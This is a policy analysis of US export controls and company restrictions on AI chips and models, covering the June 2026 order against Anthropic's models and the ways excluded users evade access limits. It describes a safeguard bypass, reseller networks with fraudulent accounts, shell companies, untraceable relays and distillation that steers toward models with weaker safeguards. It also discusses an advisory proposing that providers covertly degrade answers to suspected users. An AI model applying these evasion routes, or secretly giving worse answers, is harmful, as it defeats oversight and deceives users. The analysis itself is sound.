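A threshold gives customers a reason to split their orders. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that are physically or digitally connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data to work as one. A cloud company that splits a 2,000-chip rental among three connected sites is still providing 2,000 chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would count their computing power together, and whether to keep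 the computing for restricted customers separate.

BIS's rule does not clearly say whether to combine the computing that separate customers rent at one site, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s there, neither reaches the threshold, but together they use 12.7 million TPP. Combining them would make the rule easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove that two customers were really one. But a large cloud company with a few dozen small Chinese clients could then need a licence even if none of them was doing anything worrying.

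BIS wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but its definition of linked sites makes the threshold look much stronger against training. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so dividing them among unconnected data centres makes training much harder. A finished model can run on separate groups of chips that answer different users without communicating. To run one, a company could in principle rent amounts below the threshold from several unconnected operators, and no single operator would see the total.

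As a fallback, BIS can use is-informed letters for items that present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted use. This lets it respond to a suspicious pattern of small rentals, but only after it discovers the pattern.

The rule may also push restricted customers towards smaller operators. A global cloud company with connected sites will quickly reach the threshold of 12 million TPP and has lawyers who will recognise this, while a small data centre with 700 chips cannot reach it on its own. If the large companies drop their Chinese clients to avoid the paperwork, some of that business will go to operators that BIS knows less about.

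### Arguments over the rule

BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing ones, and the argument is strong. Barring a Chinese company from buying 10,000 chips for its subsidiary in Malaysia achieves little if the company can rent 10,000 identical chips nearby.

A rental operator can see how many chips a customer is using and can cut off access the same day, whereas nobody can switch off a chip smuggled into China. In terms of the net-denial formula in the first section, closing down rental will move some customers to diverted or Chinese-made chips. The rule could therefore replace a use that American officials could have monitored with one that they cannot. BIS tried to limit this by adding the licence requirement for the five countries at the same time, but smugglers may move to a sixth.

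American policy on direct sales makes the position harder to explain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that, under an earlier rule, it considers licences case by case for sales of certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to customers in China itself. The same company might therefore be able to buy H200s for Shanghai under one licence but need another to rent them in Tokyo. Supporters can reply that the purpose of requiring licences is to let BIS set conditions in both places. That argument holds only if BIS decides both kinds of application consistently.

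China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted alone, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Authority and enforcement

The rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on remote use. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act but issued the rule without waiting for it. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has legal authority for every part of the rule.

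BIS can most easily defend the rule's requirement for new chips that an exporter knows are going to a data centre with large Chinese customers, because it has plenty of experience in restricting what foreign buyers may do with American goods. The rule is harder to defend where chips are already abroad and the operator merely accepts a new customer, because in this supposed transfer the chips neither move nor change owner. The demand that existing services obtain a licence within 90 days is weaker still, since it can apply even when nothing has changed. A court could strike down that demand and leave the control on new shipments in place.

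BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, 29 days before the deadline for existing data centres, so BIS has little time to correct any problems that operators report. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that unusual phrase as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS must still process the licences and enforce the rule.

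BIS must decide on data centres with Chinese customers, review chip sales to companies in five sizeable markets and check monthly reports on sales to American companies. It has recently been slow to list companies. Megaspeed was under investigation from 2024 but did not go on the Entity List until November 2026, and Commerce had listed nobody for the previous 13 months. Some of that delay was probably due to policy rather than a shortage of staff, because The Korea Times also reports that the government had held off listing several Chinese technology companies. More inspectors would not speed up cases that political leaders choose not to pursue.

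The rule leaves most of the daily checking to exporters and data centres, which know more about their customers than BIS does but also earn money from them. It gives honest operators a strong reason to ask who is using their chips, but it is weaker against dishonest ones, who can give whatever answers satisfy the checks.

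## The June 2026 order limiting two models by nationality

BIS's November rule requires data centres to find out who owns their large customers. Five months earlier, the Commerce Department had given Anthropic the harder task of telling American users from foreign ones, starting on a Friday evening, on a service used by hundreds of millions of people.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including filters that block requests that look like help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. (The Mythos preview of April was an earlier model.)

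Within days the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a similar account from Politico, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

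Anthropic received Commerce's is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence for any export, reexport or transfer of the two models. This covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

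The order formally required licences, which Anthropic could have applied for. But the company had none that evening and no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A passport check would not have been enough, because the order exempted a French engineer with a green card but not a French colleague on a temporary visa.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. A Canadian researcher at Anthropic could therefore work on Mythos 5 again but not Fable 5, although the two share the same underlying model. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

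| Dates | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | More than 100 approved US companies and agencies, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks under way on adding others |

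### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if the government recalled a model over every flaw of this size. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and open process. Amodei had proposed the same thing in an essay days before the letter arrived.

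The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, though the company supplied nearly all of it. Anthropic reports that it tested eight other models, including a smaller one of its own, and that all could reproduce the most serious result in the Amazon report. It also claims that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly. The government may have had evidence it did not share, since even the letter gave no details of its concern.

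Outside critics mostly thought the order did more harm than good. The R Street Institute quotes a cybersecurity researcher who called the order an own goal, because the Amazon team had asked the questions that defenders normally ask. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, also concludes that the shutdown hurt network defenders.

Some observers suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. Just Security points out that Commerce did not explain why it had singled out the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Courts have since disagreed about that label. A judge in California called it unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, while Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington sided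 with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the June order. But the theory is weaker than it looked on 12 June, because within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

Nationality had no clear connection to the problem. A way around a safeguard works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and if Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, every American user would have kept access. Anthropic's repair was to train a new filter that applies to everyone. It says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and also stops more harmless coding requests than before. When the controls ended, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out,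 and the company restored their access along with everyone else's.

Commerce most likely wanted the model fixed or withdrawn, and used export law because that was the power it could use the same day. The order applied different rules to people by nationality because export law does.

### The two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the authority Commerce had claimed.

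The order's first ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. These controls are not limited to a few hostile countries. Although a frontier model seems to fit that description, the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and Mayer Brown observes that Commerce never named what Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary for. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology, even though the regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996.

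Even a valid control on the models would restrict only their export, so Commerce would still have to overcome its own advisory opinions on remote use.

The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this fear a factual basis. But the Harvard Law Review calls the choice of section odd, because Commerce used a rule about a short list of countries to restrict citizens of every foreign country, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses concerned it.

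Diversion is a fair concern, but it doesn't explain why the order restricted users worldwide and exempted Americans. Commerce could argue that a Chinese or Russian spy would be unlikely to register under a Chinese or Russian name, and that only a worldwide rule would be safe because an account in Toronto might be a front. But a spy could just as easily use an account in Ohio.

The Harvard essay identifies another possible defense for Anthropic in section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public three days before the letter. If merely using a model counts as receiving it, as Commerce's theory requires, a very large number of people had already received Fable 5. If it doesn't, users had received nothing and there was no export to control. The argument is open to challenge because Anthropic never let the public copy or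 pass on the model, but Commerce would have had to answer it.

Other powers fit no better. The Treasury's sanctions reach "transactions" as well as exports, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the use of that power against "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional route, in which BIS identifies the technical features that worry it and publishes a control in the regulations' temporary category for new items. Every developer would then know what the control covered, but the process would have taken longer than issuing the order did.

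Rozenshtein judged the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay describes the fit as strained. The two views are closer than they sound, because Rozenshtein's qualified approval does not easily extend to a ban on all foreign use.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains that the company is American but its software team includes Canadians who work from Canada, so the order covered them directly. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers and that the model and its output were informational materials.

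Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". "Existential" is a strong word for losing a tool that had been on the market for three days, when Anthropic's other models still worked. Legion reasoned that AI advances so fast that a firm cannot regain ground it loses during a suspension. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, was also motivated by a broader worry that the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

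Anthropic was not a party to Legion's suit. It negotiated instead, and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. In *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

HSF Kramer concludes that a company may get a better result, faster, by talking to regulators than by suing them. That was probably true for Anthropic. But when no affected company sues, no court decides whether the order was lawful, and Commerce can send the same letter again.

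### From a ban to a list of partners

The letter of 26 June replaced the ban on Mythos 5 with a preference system. Anthropic now had to check whether each user's employer was on a list, rather than the user's nationality as the first letter had required. A Canadian at an approved American power company could use Mythos 5, but an American at an unlisted start-up could not.

A developer can apply a rule like that because it can check a customer's name against a list of about a hundred organisations in minutes. Commerce also exempted the partners' foreign employees, so those companies did not have to sort their staff by nationality.

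National origin still mattered, but at the level of the organisation. Anthropic described the approved partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Before the order, the company had chosen its own partners. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including hospitals, water companies and electricity suppliers, so that they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. The first list of approved partners after the ban included none of the foreign organisations.

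Lists of approved companies have their own drawbacks. An approved company can use the best available tool to find and repair flaws in its software, while its unapproved competitor waits. Whoever draws up the list can also reward friends. Nothing suggests that this happened in June, but outsiders have no way to check when a list is made by private letter.

### The voluntary review

The government had already planned a more orderly version of this system. On 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a review that developers could choose to join.

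In the review, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, uses a secret set of tests to decide whether a model's ability to attack computer systems makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The public might wait much longer than 30 days, because the partners get access first. An abandoned draft from May had set the government's access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

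The review includes no test of origin. Its text does not reserve partner status for American organisations, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Collecting confidential details of the most powerful models on government computers would also give hackers an attractive target.

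A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished on schedule by 1 August. Officials presented it on 4 August to Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The large developers had not seen the details before then. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

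Keeping the tests secret may be justified, since publishing a test of cyberattack skills would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because a foreign company that wants to become a trusted partner needs to know whether it can apply, and a small developer that missed the August meeting has to decide whether to join a scheme it hasn't read.

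How voluntary the scheme is depends on what happens to a company that declines. Anthropic had shown the government its new model before release but still received the June letter after refusing to withdraw Fable 5. When the controls ended, it promised designated officials expanded early access to future models, staff to help them test, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing. Still, HSF Kramer doubts that a developer can safely stay out of a voluntary review when the government has just shown it can impose export controls overnight.

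### GPT-5.6

The government also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, but without a letter. In late June it asked the company to hold back the general release, and OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Mayer Brown quotes a statement in which OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks later.

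Both developers had a delay of two to three weeks before general access, Anthropic by legal order and OpenAI by request. The delay disrupted Anthropic's customers more, because Fable 5 disappeared from products that already used it, while nobody had built anything on GPT-5.6 when OpenAI held it back. A staged release also needs no nationality check, because the developer starts with no users and adds customers it knows. If the government is worried that a safeguard might fail, it loses little by asking for time before a release, and it avoids having to sort through millions of existing users afterwards.

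However, the request had no public legal basis that OpenAI could have challenged. Legion took an order to court, but OpenAI's customers had no order to contest.

### Allied governments

The June order made no exception for allies. When G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days later, several delegations raised the matter with Lutnick over dinner. According to The Straits Times, diplomatic sources told Reuters about a plan to give "trusted partners" access, and one source said these partners could be countries or companies.

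*Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), from the conservative American outlet Human Events, repeats a report that the administration had refused G7 allies access to Anthropic's best models. The evidence for an outright refusal is weak. The White House said publicly only that it had an open line to its allies. Both accounts could be true if the administration refused access for the time being while discussing terms for later. Either way, the first partner list, released ten days after the summit, included only American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to add international ones. Allied citizens regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, along with everyone else.

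The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, stopping its evaluation of the two models. Doubts about Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the order, and the institute was one of the few outside bodies able to check them. Anthropic had named it among the organisations that helped to test the safeguards before launch.

The institute's difficulties continued after the order ended. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, and the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received it for testing beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release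 Testing* reports that government researchers had previously received unreleased versions at several stages of development, together with internal security information.

British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist to stay in line with the administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with the company. The June controls had ended two months earlier, so they cannot directly explain the decision to skip the tests. If the officials are right, a company was limiting access by country without being ordered to, which would be much harder for an ally to detect or challenge than an order.

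In an August white paper, described in *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the University of Surrey argues that Britain should rethink its use of foreign models in critical infrastructure now that the US government has shown it can withdraw them. A British water company that depends on an American model can hardly build its own, and the white paper concedes that sovereign control of AI is a complex problem.

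### Why the case says little about evasion

Eighteen days was too short a time to learn how people would have evaded the order, and for most of that time a total ban left nobody with access. The ban stopped diversion and relocation completely. An American could not pass Fable 5's answers to a friend in Paris because no American could get any, and moving to another country would not have helped because nobody there had access either.

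The order succeeded, but it also shut out people it was never meant to exclude. Anthropic has not published how many of the two models' customers were foreign. The Mythos 5 partners, organisations that Anthropic had already vetted for defensive work, probably lost the most per user. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so they had no equal substitute. Ordinary Fable 5 users could switch to another public model the same evening, and rival companies soon invited them to.

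Access was selective only between 26 and 30 June, when more than 100 organisations had Mythos 5 and no one else did. An employee at one of them may have run a query for a friend outside, but four days would have been too short for anyone to notice a pattern.

A future order might work differently, because Anthropic changed its privacy policy while the controls were in force to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes this was an attempt to comply. A company with that information could cut off foreign users and keep serving Americans, who could then share their access with foreigners.

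## Company exclusions by country and owner, and how excluded users get in

AI companies also limit access by national origin on their own initiative, through their terms of service. A customer who gets around such a limit breaks a contract, and the usual penalty is losing the account.

### Country lists and the majority-ownership rule

The most common limit is a list of countries where the company offers its service. Companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had no access to Anthropic's commercial services even before September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, and that OpenAI warns that anyone who uses or resells it from an unsupported country may be suspended. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi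 false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian account of a CNBC report, says that American companies restrict services including Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in Iran, Russia and North Korea because of sanctions.

American developers could probably have served ordinary Chinese customers over an API under BIS's earlier advice on remote use. But Anthropic says it stays out of China for national security reasons.

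On 4 September 2025 Anthropic added an ownership test to its country list. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled, through its ownership, from a country where Claude is unavailable, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) calls it the first public move of this kind by a major American AI company and says it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions.

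The 50 per cent ownership test is precise, but the broader clause about control is not. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Kuala Lumpur. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company only 36 per cent of the software firm, yet it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels. Anthropic could exclude the firm under the control clause and probably would. It would also need that clause to exclude a business owned by one individual in Shanghai, because the 50 per cent test counts only owners that are companies. BIS may have to defend its reading of "ultimate parent" in court, whereas Anthropic can decide doubtful cases itself.

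Anthropic gives two main reasons for the rule. The first is that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad faces the same pressure as its parent. The second is that a subsidiary could use Claude to help build a rival model. The second reason applies to AI laboratories and perhaps to large technology companies, but hardly to other businesses the rule excludes, such as a Chinese-owned hotel in Paris.

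### What each check can establish

A rule about countries and owners is only as good as the provider's information about its customers. Providers have five main kinds of evidence.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network location | Where the connection appears to come from | Where the user is, if the traffic passes through a relay |
| Phone number | That someone can receive a code on that number | Who holds the phone, and in which country |
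| Payment card | Which country's bank issued the card | Whether the payer is the cardholder, and who uses the account |
| Identity document | The name and nationality of the person on the document | Who uses the account afterwards, and for which employer |
| Ownership records | The declared owners of a named company | Hidden owners, and whether the user works for that company |

The Canadian engineer from the first section would pass most of these checks because she connects from California, probably with an American phone and bank card, and has a Canadian passport. Anthropic's published rule wouldn't bar her from opening a personal account. But it would exclude her if her Singapore employer opened the account, because the firm has a Chinese parent, which only ownership records would reveal.

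An identity document is the best of the five at establishing who somebody is, but most company exclusions don't depend on the nationality it shows. They allow a Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin and works for a German firm, but not an American working in Shanghai. Requiring a document is more useful against mass registration, because a network seeking thousands of accounts then needs thousands of people or convincing forgeries.

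Anthropic's privacy policy now allows the company to collect citizenship and nationality data, a change noticed by HSF Kramer. This data would help with another order like the one in June, but it would do little to help enforce the company's own majority-ownership rule because it doesn't show who owns a user's employer.

Anthropic asks only some users for identity documents. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its systems can require a user to verify their identity when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Honest customers who are asked to verify also lose their accounts if they have no suitable document or refuse to send a passport to an AI company. Anthropic gives no figures for how many banned users were honest.

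### How many flagged accounts are really excluded users

Even a fairly accurate check can flag mostly the wrong people when few accounts belong to excluded users. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1 per cent of which belong to excluded users, and its check catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The check would correctly flag 9,000 accounts and wrongly flag 19,800. These inputs are invented because no provider in this section publishes its own.

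| | Excluded users | Permitted users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 28,800 flagged accounts, or 31 per cent, belong to excluded users. If the provider bans every flagged account, it loses more than two honest customers for each excluded user it removes.

A provider can raise the share of flags that are correct by checking only accounts that already look suspicious. Suppose it picks out 50,000 accounts, 8,000 of which belong to excluded users, and the check is as accurate as before. The check flags 7,200 excluded users and 840 honest ones, so about 90 per cent of the flags are correct. But 2,800 excluded users keep their accounts instead of 1,000, because 2,000 never looked suspicious and the check misses another 800.

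The design of the first screening determines which honest customers have to prove they are eligible. A mismatch between a customer's card, phone and location is a reasonable warning sign, but it is also normal for foreign students, migrants and people on business trips. A test meant to find evasion of national-origin limits will therefore tend to flag people who have moved between countries.

The harm to a wrongly flagged customer depends on how the provider responds. A request for a passport is an inconvenience, and a customer who loses an account can at least complain. But an advisory issued by three US security agencies on 8 September 2026 suggests that providers should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers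 and have no way of knowing. In the first example, 19,800 permitted users could be making decisions based on degraded answers.

The 90 per cent catch rate also gives less protection against someone who opens accounts in bulk. If a network opened 20,000 accounts, and they were no easier to catch than anyone else's, about 2,000 would still work.

### Resellers, false names and other companies' products

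Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a commercial reseller that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms. The reseller replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and mixed suspicious traffic with ordinary customers' requests, which made the two harder to tell apart.

Resellers are the most important route because the excluded user doesn't have to deceive anybody. The reseller opens the accounts and sells access to people in China or elsewhere, who may never see a registration form. Anthropic says these networks use false identities and stolen payment cards, and often credentials stolen from real companies. When the credentials are stolen, the checks on the customer may have been accurate, since the customer really is, for example, a software company in Ohio. That company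 may have to pay for other people's use of its account.

A simpler route for excluded companies is to use affiliates abroad, which the September 2025 rule was meant to prevent. The rule excludes an affiliate that declares its parent, but Anthropic claims that MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, set up a reselling service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If this is right, a search of ownership records would have found no reason to exclude the shell company.

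Excluded users can also reach a model through another company's product. A company that builds Claude into its own software has customers whom Anthropic may never see. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to trace every internal tool, affiliate and managed service that could pass requests to a restricted model. It also says that some cloud providers and aggregators (services that offer many developers' models through one connection) strip out the information identifying the original user.

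Anthropic's best-documented example of evasion is a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many were virologists, and some had links to military institutions. The platform routed their traffic through the United States and reached Claude through a service that keeps no record of what users write, so Anthropic could not read the conversations later. Anthropic found the platform in May 2026 only because a safety filter blocked a request about making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator was back within days, and the researchers continued to reach the models through partner services that keep no records.

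Some excluded users reached Claude without trying to. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, submitted Chinese surveillance footage of a single person for analysis, which Moonshot sent on to the American company. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment.

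The Moonshot case also shows why counting each account's requests isn't enough to catch evasion. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told CNBC that one warning sign is an account that sends thousands of questions where a normal user sends a few dozen. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day if spread evenly. Anthropic says a campaign by Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 each, which is much easier to notice.

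Klein said that stopping such access completely is very hard but slowing it down is worthwhile. This seems a fair description of what a country exclusion can achieve against a determined company. An exclusion probably stops a larger share of casual users, who have less reason to pay a reseller and can use a Chinese model instead. Nobody has published an estimate of how many give up.

### What customers of unofficial resellers receive

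Most of the evidence about resellers comes from the companies whose restrictions they evade. The study by Zhang and colleagues, who work at a German research centre and a Canadian university, is an exception. They call the resellers "shadow APIs", a category that excludes official cloud channels and services that disclose where their models come from.

To find the resellers, the researchers began with papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects whose published code used a commercial language model, 21 connected to an unofficial reseller. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for those resellers' web addresses, found more projects and resellers, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 resellers and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where access is restricted, such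 as China.

The sample covers researchers who publish their code, so it is weak evidence of how common resellers are among businesses or private users. But it shows that many people used resellers quite openly for legitimate work. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration in China. Four had shut down by the time of writing.

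The researchers then tested whether three popular services supplied the models they advertised, checking eight models at each. Language models answer in recognisably different ways, so the researchers sent each service a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

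In six of the 11 failures, the closest match was a weaker model than the one advertised. Two services, for example, appeared to sell GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, as GPT-5. In four other failures, the closest match was newer or larger than the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. In the last, it looked like an older version of the advertised model. Some resellers may therefore be careless about which model they supply, or find it convenient to run only a few.

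A match of this kind is evidence of which model is running but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues measured the method's reliability on six test services of their own, three honest and three that swapped the model. The method wrongly flagged an honest service 3 per cent of the time and missed a swap 5 per cent of the time. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest combinations would produce about one flag, so error can hardly explain 11 flags. But the trial covered only three kinds of swap, and the method may do worse on others. The results apply only to the three services tested, during the weeks of the test.

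A correct match did not guarantee good answers either. All three services appeared to supply the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on American medical exam questions the model scored about 37 per cent through them and nearly 84 per cent through Google. The study doesn't establish why.

The net-denial formula in the first section counts diverted access in full because it assumes the excluded party gets the original product. That is usually right for chips, but for resold API access the formula understates how much the limit denies, since some of what is resold is a weaker model under a false name. This substitution could also harm the official provider, because a published paper may attribute the weaker model's mistakes to the real one.

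### Ability that stays after the account is closed

A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through a reseller loses access when Anthropic closes the account. But a laboratory that has used distillation, training its own model on Claude's answers, keeps the abilities its model gained even if Anthropic closes every account.

If the laboratory that broke the rule releases its model's weights, people who never had a Claude account can also benefit from the copied ability. In the formula, distillation raises q, the quality of the substitute. With the invented numbers from the first section, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces net denial from 30 units to 25, even though no one else has gained access to the original model.

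Distillation is a standard and legitimate technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, and Anthropic acknowledges doing so. It objects to large-scale copying without permission and through false accounts.

Anthropic argues that copied models are not only unearned but also more dangerous, because the original's safeguards don't carry over. This is plausible, since a laboratory that trains on a model's answers about programming has no particular reason to copy its refusals. But a Chinese developer can add its own safeguards, and Anthropic's argument holds only if it doesn't add enough.

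A laboratory can obtain a model's outputs without having an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors. Intermediaries had saved their own customers' conversations and sold them. No check on SenseTime could have stopped this, because the conversations were between Claude and other users. Those users may have been permitted to use Claude and not known that their conversations were being saved.

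Country exclusions seem to have done less to prevent distillation than limits on what models provide to all users. Anthropic now shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. It also reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, stopped trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills because the model's cyber safeguards interfered. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Stricter safeguards on one model may therefore shift copying to other models.

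Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its April preview, which only approved partners could use. A list of approved users seems harder to get around than open registration that excludes some countries, though Anthropic could have missed some attempts.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both made public accusations in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were collecting its models' answers. Mahmood later testified to the same committee, quoting OpenAI's description of the Chinese companies' methods as "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

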